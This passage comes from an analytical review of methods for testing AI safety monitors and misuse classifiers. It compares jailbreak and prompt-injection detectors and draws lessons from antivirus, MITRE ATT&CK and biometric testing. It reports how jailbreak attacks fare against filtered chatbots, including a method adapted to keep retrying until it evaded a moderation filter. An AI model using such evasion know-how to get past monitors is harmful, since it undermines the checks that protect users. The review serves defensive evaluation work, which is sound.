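| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The first three monitors were much worse at catching the new attacks, but LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about a fifth of the attacks in both sets. Its accuracy fell by 26 points almost entirely because the two sets had different shares of harmless prompts. Young's conclusion that every monitor did substantially worse on new attacks is therefore too strong.

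Young regards Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the monitor that generalises best, because its accuracy fell least. It caught more of the new attacks than Qwen3Guard-8B, but it correctly classified only 66% of the harmless prompts, compared with 91% for Qwen3Guard-8B. In 11% of its replies, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it. A small drop in accuracy can mean that a monitor was already doing badly on familiar prompts.

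The results also allow a rough comparison between jailbreaks circulating online and prompts written by researchers. On average, the ten monitors missed 46% of the jailbreaks that people had shared online in 2022 and 2023. They missed between 8% and 24% of harmful requests from the research benchmark JailbreakBench, depending on the category, and between 74% and 88% of the prompts in each of five main groups of new prompts. The benchmark requests were mostly blunt and the new prompts were deliberately subtle, so researchers' prompts were both the easiest and the hardest to catch in the test. How well a monitor would do against a paid service's prompts depends on which of these they resemble.

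### Specialised classifiers and general models

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) compares specialised products with general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. The researchers, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, simply told the general models to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. Their benchmark, BELLS, has 990 direct prompts, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions that use jailbreaks.

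The BELLS score is a weighted average of three rates:

score = 0.25 × d₁ + 0.25 × d₂ + 0.5 × (1 − f)

Here d₁ is the detection rate on harmful prompts with a jailbreak, d₂ is the detection rate on direct harmful prompts, and f is the false positive rate on direct harmless prompts. A classifier that flags either nothing or everything scores 0.5.

The general models scored higher than the specialised products. Some of the products had apparently learned to recognise jailbreak templates rather than harmful requests. They flagged almost any question in a familiar template, even one asking for a hot chocolate recipe, and often missed a harmful question asked directly. Two of them missed every direct request in some of the most dangerous categories. One of the two did well against elaborate jailbreaks but missed every jailbreak of a much simpler kind, which it presumably hadn't seen in training.

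The comparison is a little unfair to products that are meant only to detect jailbreaks or prompt injections. The researchers reply that a filter in real use has to deal with every kind of misuse. The score is also lenient in one way, because it leaves out harmless questions inside jailbreak templates, so the hot chocolate errors did not count against the products that made them.

A general model can also be a poor monitor. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four differently worded instructions for detecting prompt injections. Its detection rate ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. The models in BELLS are much larger than Llama-3.1-8B and may be more consistent.

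The BELLS tests took place in early 2025, and both products and models have changed since. *BELLS-O* (2026) extends the comparison to 33 systems from 17 developers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and also measures speed and cost. Its prompts are a mix of handwritten, external and AI-generated ones, so it too mainly tests systems on unfamiliar prompts.

### Attacks on a chatbot with filters

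A filter that misses many attacks can still protect a chatbot well if those attacks don't work on the chatbot itself, or if a second filter catches the harmful answer. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that most jailbreak research tests the chatbot alone. They ran ten published attack methods against chatbots with filters on both the input and the output. In this setup, an attack succeeds only if the prompt passes the first filter, the chatbot gives a harmful answer and the answer passes the second filter.

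The researchers used 417 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. The table gives results for Mistral-7B, one of the more vulnerable chatbots, averaged over the nine methods they tried on it. The false positive rates come from a separate test on ordinary prompts.

| Filter | Attacks that passed both checks | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 30% | 5% |
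| LlamaGuard | 11% | 6% |
| o3, a general OpenAI model | 2% | 14% |

Without a filter, the attacks produced a harmful answer 76% of the time. The percentages in the table also count attempts that got no harmful answer, so the true success rates with a filter can be no higher. Published success rates for research jailbreaks therefore greatly overstate how often the same attacks would succeed against a chatbot with a good filter.

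Xin and colleagues make the stronger claim that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack method they tried. This claim means little, because one of their six filters, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless prompt. The figures for LlamaGuard and o3 are better evidence. o3 performed better than LlamaGuard but was slower and cost more. It took about seven seconds and cost about one US cent per exchange, while LlamaGuard took about 0.03 seconds.

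OpenAI's moderation service did much better in Xin and colleagues' study than in Shen and colleagues', where it stopped only about 13% of the successful attacks. The research attacks may have been easier to detect than prompts in circulation, the opposite of what is usually expected. But the studies are also years apart and used different questions, and Xin and colleagues filtered the prompt as well as the answer, any of which could explain the difference.

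The attacks in the main experiment were designed to beat the chatbot, not the filter. In a smaller test, the researchers changed one method so that it kept trying until its result also got past OpenAI's moderation service. The method's success rate with the filter in place rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without a filter. The average number of rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4. The low rates in the table are therefore a better guide to the success of attackers who reuse published methods than of sellers who test their products against the filter.

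### Adding newer attacks to the training data

If classifiers miss attacks because the attacks are unfamiliar, training on more of them should help. 0DIN, a company that pays security researchers for attacks on AI products, tested this in *SusFactor* (Silverstein, Golub and colleagues). It trained one classifier on 68,935 prompts, including 3,426 attacks that researchers had submitted for payment, and another without those attacks. It then tested both on 338 successful attacks and 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench.

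| Training data | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| With bounty attacks | 12.1% | 9.0% | 0.954 |
| Without bounty attacks | 77.5% | 1.0% | 0.733 |

Some of the improvement in detection came with more false positives, but the rise in AUC shows that the classifier also got much better at telling attacks from harmless prompts. This is a large effect given that the bounty attacks made up only 5% of the training data.

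The test attacks may not have been new to the classifier. Silverstein and colleagues checked that none of the JailbreakBench prompts appeared word for word in the training data. But they say the bounty collection includes attacks in the style of a well-known research method, and JailbreakBench uses the same method. When trained without the bounty attacks, the classifier missed 85% to 96% of the attacks in the three test sets made by this method or a closely related one, but only 32% of those in the fourth. The bounty attacks may have helped mainly by giving the classifier examples of this method.

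Security researchers made the bounty attacks to expose weaknesses in commercial AI products. The study calls these attacks real-world data, but they are closer to other researcher-made attacks than to a criminal service's prompts. 0DIN runs the bounty, so it has an interest in the result. The study did not test whether adding the same number of attacks from a public source would have helped as much, and it trained each version only once.

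Live traffic is another source of new attacks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a monitor that the Chinese security company Sangfor deployed in March 2026. Most of its roughly 200,000 training examples came from the company's own security team, and the rest came from public benchmarks. From April to June, the researchers checked the traffic that the monitor had let through for threats it had missed.

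The researchers selected six kinds of threat for further work. Three were unfamiliar ways of disguising a request, and three were harmful subjects the monitor had not been trained to cover, such as help with gambling. Collecting more jailbreak techniques would not have closed the gap in subjects. The researchers picked all six because current monitors struggle with them, so these threats are examples of what in-house attacks can leave out and don't indicate how often the monitor failed.

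### Thresholds and comparisons chosen afterwards

Poorly placed thresholds affect monitors as well as deepfake detectors. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tested a prompt classifier on three kinds of attack unlike its training data. At its default threshold of 0.25, the classifier caught all 60 attacks of the first kind and all 100 of the second, but none of the 60 attacks of the third. At a threshold of 0.03, it caught all of the third kind too. It caught only 7% of the second kind without a step that restores disguised text before the classifier reads it.

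*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Some detectors still ranked unfamiliar prompt injections above harmless prompts reasonably well, but their detection rates fell drastically at thresholds strict enough for normal use.

Lowering the threshold is harder than it looks because the developer has to choose it before the new attacks arrive. Choosing with hindsight is a common problem in evaluation, and Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, measured its effect in the related field of safety routers, which are programs that decide which of several AI models should answer each request. Researchers usually compare a router with the single model that gives the fewest harmful answers. If they pick that model by its results on the test requests, it has an advantage that nobody could have in practice.

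Picking a model with hindsight instead of from the training data reduced harmful answers by about 3 percentage points when there were 44 models to choose from and requests were divided at random between training and testing. The difference grew to about 11 points when the test requests came from categories missing from the training data. That was enough to change whether the router did better or worse than a single model. It gave harmful answers 8 points more often than a model picked with hindsight, but 3 points less often than one picked from the training data.

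A test of monitors can go wrong in the same way if researchers choose the threshold or the rival monitor after seeing the results on unfamiliar attacks. Reflex-Guard's scores contained enough information to catch the third kind of attack at a threshold of 0.03, but an operator who had not seen these results might not have set the threshold that low.

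## Choosing the attacks a safety monitor is tested on

Developers have to choose both thresholds and test attacks before they know what attackers will send. The right test attacks depend on what the developers want to learn. To estimate how many attacks a monitor will miss in ordinary use, they need test attacks in roughly the proportions real attackers send. They can largely ignore those proportions if they want to learn the worst a determined attacker could do, because that attacker will use whatever works.

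### Average, expected harm and worst case

These aims can favour different monitors. The table gives invented figures for two monitors and three kinds of attack, with harm in arbitrary units.

| Kind of attack | Attempts per 1,000 | Harm per miss | Monitor A catches | Monitor B catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts copied from a forum | 800 | 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Output of a paid tool | 190 | 2 | 90% | 50% |
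| Experts' own attacks | 10 | 200 | 60% | 80% |

Monitor A has the better average, catching 93.7% of all attempts to Monitor B's 82.3%. Expected harm also takes account of how much damage each miss does. If n is the number of attempts of a kind, d the detection rate and h the harm per miss, then the expected harm H is

H = n₁(1 − d₁)h₁ + n₂(1 − d₂)h₂ + n₃(1 − d₃)h₃

This comes to 878 units for Monitor A and 670 for Monitor B, so B is better. B misses nearly three times as many attacks overall as A, but half as many of the experts' attacks, which cause most of the damage.

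A also has the higher worst-case detection rate, since its lowest rate for any kind of attack is 60% and B's is 50%. But an attacker trying to do the most damage would use an expert attack against either monitor, causing an average of 80 units of harm per attempt against A and 40 against B. A tester who reports a "worst case" therefore has to say whether it means the lowest detection rate or the greatest harm.

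B's lead on expected harm depends on two numbers that are hard to know. If experts made fewer than five of every thousand attempts, or if each of their successes did less than 96 units of harm, A would be better. If testers publish the detection rate for each kind of attempt, rather than only an average, readers can recalculate the expected harm with their own estimates.

The same reasoning can show whether a defence is worth using. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* compares an ordinary classifier, which every attack defeats, with a robust one, which makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs but loses no accuracy under attack. If the ordinary classifier is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust one must be at least 94.05% accurate to be the better choice. The paper concludes that most companies should not build a robust classifier.

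That example assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If missing an attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary error, the robust classifier is the better choice under the paper's equation even if it is right only 48% of the time. The paper acknowledges that the harm from different errors can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan out of the lender's reach. For a monitor that guards against help with weapons, the estimate of harm could easily matter more than any measured detection rate.

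### How antivirus testers choose samples

Antivirus testers have argued about sample choice for decades. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), founded in 2008, brings together security companies and the laboratories that test their products. Its *Sample Selection for Testing* (2016) recommends samples that are real, common, fresh, varied and collected independently of the companies under test. "Varied" here means that the set should match the real distribution of attacks relevant to the test. This suits a test that estimates expected misses, but a laboratory that follows the advice will include few rare attacks, however harmful, unless it sets out to test them.

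AMTSO also warns laboratories not to rely on antivirus products to decide which samples are malicious, especially if they will then test the same products. It adds that scanning samples on a shared service may reveal the test set to vendors in advance. Researchers have nevertheless often had to use existing detectors to label their data. Kaya and colleagues labelled malware by the verdicts of antivirus engines, and some of the audio labels in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* depended on commercial detectors.

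Scams are harder to sample because the pages behind them disappear quickly. AMTSO's *Scam and Phishing Testing Guidelines* (2026) tell testers to confirm that each page works at the time of the test, and not to penalise a product for failing to block a dead one. Testers can take addresses from shared lists, but vendors probably read the same lists, so a product may block a page only because someone has already reported it. Testers can also build imitation pages. These have no reputation, the record of past behaviour that many products check, so a product may treat them differently from real ones.

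AMTSO's most ambitious suggestion is for a laboratory to create fictional people, give each one email, messaging and social media accounts, maintain these over time and wait for scammers to make contact. The laboratory could then record a whole scam, including any move from one messaging service to another. This takes a long time, and the results would over-represent scammers who target the sort of person the laboratory invented.

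AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2018) covers what testers and vendors must tell each other. According to TechTarget, a laboratory that follows it must notify AMTSO and publish a detailed plan before the test, so that vendors can object to flaws in the design. Vendors can also challenge individual samples afterwards. AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* reports 38 such challenges in one malware test of 21 vendors' products. AV-Comparatives accepted 25, though this did not change any product's ranking.

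Critics worry that this gives vendors too much influence. Schwabe, Williamson & Wyatt's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO* (2019) notes that AMTSO has more vendors than testers. NSS Labs, a testing company, sued AMTSO and three vendors, alleging that the vendors used the voluntary standard to boycott it. A US court dismissed the antitrust claims in August 2019, partly because NSS Labs had not shown how the alleged conspiracy damaged the market. NSS Labs then dropped the suit, according to TechTarget. The ruling was about competition law, so it doesn't settle whether advance notice makes a test easier to pass.

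### Imitating a known group

For its ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE selects attackers to imitate rather than individual attack samples. ATT&CK is its public catalogue of the methods that real attackers use. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), MITRE's staff choose real groups each year and use its own software to simulate their attacks on systems that the participating products protect. In 2024, MITRE imitated North Korean hackers and two ransomware groups, using 31 techniques for LockBit, one of the ransomware groups. In 2025, it imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for deceiving employees, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group (MITRE, 2025).

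This design tests a whole attack, so a product gets several chances to notice it. But imitating one or two groups a year can't represent everything a company faces, and MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, warns against comparing results from different years. An imitation also copies a group's methods but may use different tools. A product that relies on traces of a particular tool, as many classifiers in earlier sections did, could therefore do better or worse against the imitation than against the real group.

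SecurityWeek quotes a Forrester analyst who says that any vendor claiming a score of 100% on MITRE's test is probably showing selected results, using unrealistic settings or treating the test as a competition. Techzine explains that such settings would bury a real security team in alerts. In effect, vendors lower the detection threshold for the test and don't have to deal with the false positives. MITRE began recording the number of alerts in 2024, and in 2025 it gave more weight to alerts that help a security team act.

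Igal Gofman, an engineering director at the security company CrowdStrike, called the evaluations "vendor theater" and said they had become detached from real threats. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* counted 11 participants in 2025, down from 19 the year before. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew, saying they wanted to concentrate on their products, and Clancy conceded that MITRE might have made the test too hard. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Sophos have since joined PIVOT, a programme run by the British laboratory SE Labs. When vendors can choose their test, a laboratory that uses demanding attacks may lose them to a laboratory with an easier test.

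### Attack instruments in biometric tests

Testers of face and fingerprint recognition have gone furthest towards a worst-case rule. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers attacks in which someone presents a fake to the sensor, such as a mask or a printed photograph. It groups fakes made in the same way into a species. The tester calculates a miss rate for each species, and the headline figure is the highest rate among species that take similar skill and resources to use. A system that catches every mask and photograph but only half of the replayed videos therefore has a headline miss rate of 50%, however rare replayed videos are.

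This rule stops a laboratory from hiding a weakness behind many easy attacks, but the standard does not specify which species to test. Adding a species can raise the highest miss rate but never lower it, so a vendor does best with a laboratory that tests few of them. A certificate is hard to interpret unless it lists which species the laboratory used and when it made or bought them.

The standard also leaves out attackers who bypass the camera and feed a fake video directly into the software. The European specification CEN/TS 18099, published in 2024, covers these injection attacks. It separates the injection method from the fake image or video, which it calls the instrument. This is useful for testing commercial tools, because a fraudster may get the face-swap app from one seller and the software that injects its output from another. A test of one face-swap app with one injection method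 is weak evidence of how a monitor will perform against other combinations.

### Attacks kept out of training

A held-out tool test keeps all the attacks from one tool or source out of training and then tests the classifier on them. It takes little work because it needs no new attacks, only a record of where each one came from. Aghakhani and colleagues did this with packers, and Fomin did it with prompt datasets. But the researchers already had the held-out tool, so it may resemble the tools in training more closely than the next product on the market will.

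Few researchers thoroughly test classifiers on attacks they weren't trained on. *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (Drichel, Meyer and Meyer, 2024) reviewed 14 studies of attacks on classifiers that look for infected computers. These computers find their controller's server by trying long lists of algorithm-generated domain names, which the classifiers try to recognise. Five of the studies only showed that attacks worked. Another four trained a classifier on attacks designed to fool it, but then tested it on the same attacks. The remaining five trained a classifier on one attack and tested it on one or two others.

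Drichel and colleagues built 32 attacks that use full knowledge of the classifier. They hardened one version of the classifier against all 32 attacks and each of the other versions against all but one group. The version hardened against all 32 still missed 77% of the names from one attack. When they left that attack out of the hardening, the miss rate rose to 92%, so a test on familiar attacks would have understated the miss rate by 15 percentage points. The difference was smaller for most other attacks.

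The researchers also tested the fully hardened classifier on names from four earlier studies, which introduced attacks that don't need access to the classifier. None of these names were in the training data.

| Attack from an earlier study | Missed before hardening | Missed after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| KhaosDGA | 79% | 80% |
| DeceptionDGA | 74% | 74% |
| MaskDGA | 78% | 48% |
| DeepDGA | 25% | 18% |

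Training the classifier against 32 powerful attacks did not improve its resistance to the first two attacks. Its resistance to MaskDGA improved greatly, but one of the 32 attacks was a version of MaskDGA. This is good evidence against the argument that a classifier trained to resist the strongest attacks will also resist weaker ones. But all the attacks came from researchers, so the experiment doesn't show how the classifier would perform against a tool that criminals buy.

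Hardening did help against two simple attacks that the researchers made after studying the classifier's spurious features. The miss rate fell from 99.9% to 40.0% for one and from 96.0% to 2.4% for the other, although neither attack was used in the training.

The results for the 32 attacks and the four older ones come from the first of five training runs, and some of them varied between runs. In the first run, leaving out one technique raised the miss rate on a related attack from 34% to 97%, but the other four runs showed no increase that large. A developer who trained only once could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which attacks a classifier needs to be trained on.

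### Splitting the data by date

Another way to imitate the future is to train a classifier on old attacks and test it on newer ones. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019), in *TESSERACT*, argued that malware researchers often got this wrong. Published scores for Android malware classifiers ran as high as 0.99 on F1, a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. Using about 129,000 apps from three years, the researchers showed that such scores were inflated, and they proposed three rules:

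- every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test data;
- the harmless and malicious apps in each set must come from the same period;
- the test data must contain a realistic share of malware.

If a test breaks the first rule, the classifier is trained on attacks that nobody had seen at the time it is supposed to be working. If the test breaks the second, the classifier can tell old harmless apps from new malware by signs of age that have nothing to do with whether an app is harmful.

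Pendlebury and colleagues also proposed a measure called area under time, which summarises how a classifier's performance f changes over N test periods:

AUT = [½(f₁ + f₂) + ½(f₂ + f₃) + … + ½(fₙ₋₁ + fₙ)] / (N − 1)

Here n, the number of the last period, equals N. If a detection rate is 90% in the first month, 80% in the second and 60% in the third, the AUT is 77.5%. The AUT doesn't show whether the rate rose or fell, so an operator deciding how often to retrain would also want the monthly rates.

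A date split tests the monitor on new attacks in the proportions in which they were collected, unlike a test on held-out tools. But it can't show why a score fell, since the tools, their users and the harmless material may all have changed. It also needs reliable dates. A file may first appear in a collection long after it was first used, and people copy many jailbreak prompts for years.

The two designs can also be combined. Drichel and colleagues trained their classifiers on names from before mid-November 2017 and tested them on April 2019 traffic from a different network, with 373 million harmless names. They measured detection separately for each of the 46 algorithms active that month and reported the average, the best and the worst. On average, the hardened classifiers did better than the ordinary ones.

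### Buying the tools

The most direct way to learn how a monitor handles a commercial tool is to buy the tool and test the monitor on it. Masrour and colleagues did this with one-month subscriptions to humanizers. Openly sold products are fairly cheap, but sellers update them without notice, so a laboratory has to keep buying them and record the date of each sample. Buying criminal products raises harder questions, which antivirus testers debated long ago.

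AMTSO's *Issues Involved in the “Creation” of Samples for Testing* (2016), first adopted in 2009, presents both sides of the debate over whether testers should create samples with malware kits, without choosing between them. Supporters argued that kits produce much of the malware in circulation, so running a kit is a good way to predict how a product will perform. Opponents replied that testers could collect fresh samples from the same kits, and that buying a kit supports the underground economy. Supporters answered that testers who run a kit know it made their samples, which is often difficult to establish for samples they collect.

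Both sides have a point. The studies of media from circulation lacked this certainty, but a laboratory that buys every new version of every criminal kit becomes a regular customer of criminals, and its work may help a seller advertise. A reasonable compromise is to buy legal products, such as humanizers and voice cloners, and for criminal ones to rely on samples from investigations and companies' own defences. Microsoft, for instance, attributed phishing attempts to Tycoon 2FA without having to buy the kit.

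In the same AMTSO debate, opponents of packing samples in the laboratory said that much malware used custom packers that testers could not obtain. Consistent with that objection, Aghakhani and colleagues' classifiers did much worse a decade later on packed malware from circulation than on malware packed with the tools used in training. Buying popular tools makes a test more representative only of attackers who use those tools.

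A tester can also overestimate the benefit of generating many samples. If a laboratory runs 1,000 malicious programs through ten packers, it gets 10,000 files but still has only 1,000 programs. This helps when comparing packers, because the programs stay the same, though AMTSO's debaters dismissed it as padding. It gives no more information about unfamiliar malware than the original 1,000 programs did.

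Testing on too few attacks can make a monitor look more reliable than it is. If a monitor catches all 60 attacks sampled from a popular tool, its true miss rate for that tool could still be as high as about 5%, which would let through about 50 of every 1,000 attacks.

Test sets also lose value once they are public, because developers may train on them, deliberately or not. Young suspected that this explained some monitors' high scores on public prompts. A laboratory can keep its newest samples private and publish them after replacing them. Outsiders then have to trust the current score until the samples are published and they can check how the laboratory obtained it.

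### Bounties, incident records and adaptive attacks

A bug bounty pays outsiders for attacks that work, so it can uncover methods that a company's own staff would not think of. The 0DIN study found that bounty attacks can greatly improve a classifier. But the rewards influence what people submit. If a company pays for new methods but not for copies of old ones, its collection will be varied but of little use for estimating which attacks are common.

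Incident records contain attacks made by real attackers. They are the best basis for estimating the proportions of different kinds of attack, as long as the tester remembers that they omit attacks nobody noticed. A monitor tested only on attacks it caught in the past would have a detection rate of 100%. A company can reduce this problem by having people check a random sample of the traffic its monitor let through, but if attacks are rare, the reviewers will have to read a lot of harmless material to find any.

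Adaptive attacks are the natural choice for estimating the worst case, but they take the most skilled labour. A failed attempt is hard to interpret, since a better attacker might have succeeded. The tester also has to decide how much access to the monitor the attacker gets. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, outsiders generally either could query a company's model and see its outputs or had no access at all. A test with full access to the monitor's internals may still help find weaknesses early, but its miss rate doesn't estimate how often customers of a paid tool would evade the monitor.

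### Monitors for AI agents

Testers have begun to apply this experience to AI systems. AMTSO adopted guidelines for testing products that protect AI agents on 2 September 2026, according to its list of *Documents*. In the June draft of its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), AMTSO advises testers to include an attack only if it causes harm when the product is switched off. Otherwise a monitor could lose points for missing a prompt that would never have worked. Because an update to the AI model can change whether an attack works, AMTSO suggests checking each attack before and after the test.

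Under the draft, the tester should also report when the model refuses a malicious instruction by itself, but give the monitor no credit for the refusal. This makes the result more useful to someone who plans to use the monitor with another model. But it also makes the test depend on the model the tester chose, because a model that refuses most attacks leaves few for testing the monitor, and those few may be unusually difficult.

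AMTSO asks testers to disclose how many attacks came from their own staff, public research, vendors and other sources, and to avoid relying too heavily on any one vendor. It doesn't ask for a set share from commercial tools. Testers should label each attack's severity and explain their criteria, but the draft lets them count all attacks equally and leaves weighting by harm to future versions. Under that rule, Monitor A in the invented example would probably beat Monitor B, because equal weighting gives A an average of 82% and B 73%.

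The draft excludes tests of how well a model alone resists jailbreaks. Under the draft, testers are also expected to publish their methods, and at least one laboratory, SecureIQLab, has started to do so under AMTSO's general standard. It posted its plan 12 days before it began testing, according to the record for AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026).

### How AI companies choose threats

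Government guidance leaves more of the choice to developers. In *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute recommends that a developer first state what its safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must withstand and what it assumes. It should then describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan how to reassess them after release and justify its conclusion. This order is sensible because it makes a developer commit to a threat before seeing the results. The institute does not prescribe a set of attacks or a minimum detection rate, so two developers could follow its advice and run very different tests.

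AI companies put the gravest harms first. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes protections aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and particularly at jailbreaks that work consistently enough to extract long chains of instructions. Anthropic said they were not meant to stop every narrower jailbreak or to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

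These choices answer the strongest objection to testing on popular tools, which is that the tools with the most customers may not do the most harm. Google's researchers found paid services that mostly advertised help with phishing. A test that sampled attacks in proportion to their use would consist largely of phishing requests and could contain no attempt to build a weapon. Expert attacks are therefore a reasonable starting point for testing against the gravest harms, even if such attacks are very rare.

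The same reasoning doesn't extend to fraud, phishing and other common crimes, where the total damage comes from many small successes. A good result against experts seeking weapons information is weak evidence of how well the monitor detects these crimes. A seller could also turn an expert's method into a product, which would make a rare attack common without changing how well the monitor detects it. Expected harm would then rise quickly even though the worst case stayed the same.

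AI companies have published much more about their testing priorities than about their results. For example, Anthropic's 2026 accounts of Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity classifiers gave no results for a named commercial attack tool, so outsiders can't tell whether the company tested the classifiers against any.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A list of attacks that a monitor misses would be valuable to someone selling attack tools, and a seller could even use the detection rate for one tool to advertise it. But a company could group tools into broad kinds and publish how many attacks of each kind it tried, when and where it got them, and what share its monitor caught at a stated false positive rate. In its draft, AMTSO asks for much of this and suggests that testers keep the raw prompts and logs so that an independent reviewer can check the results without making the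 attacks public.
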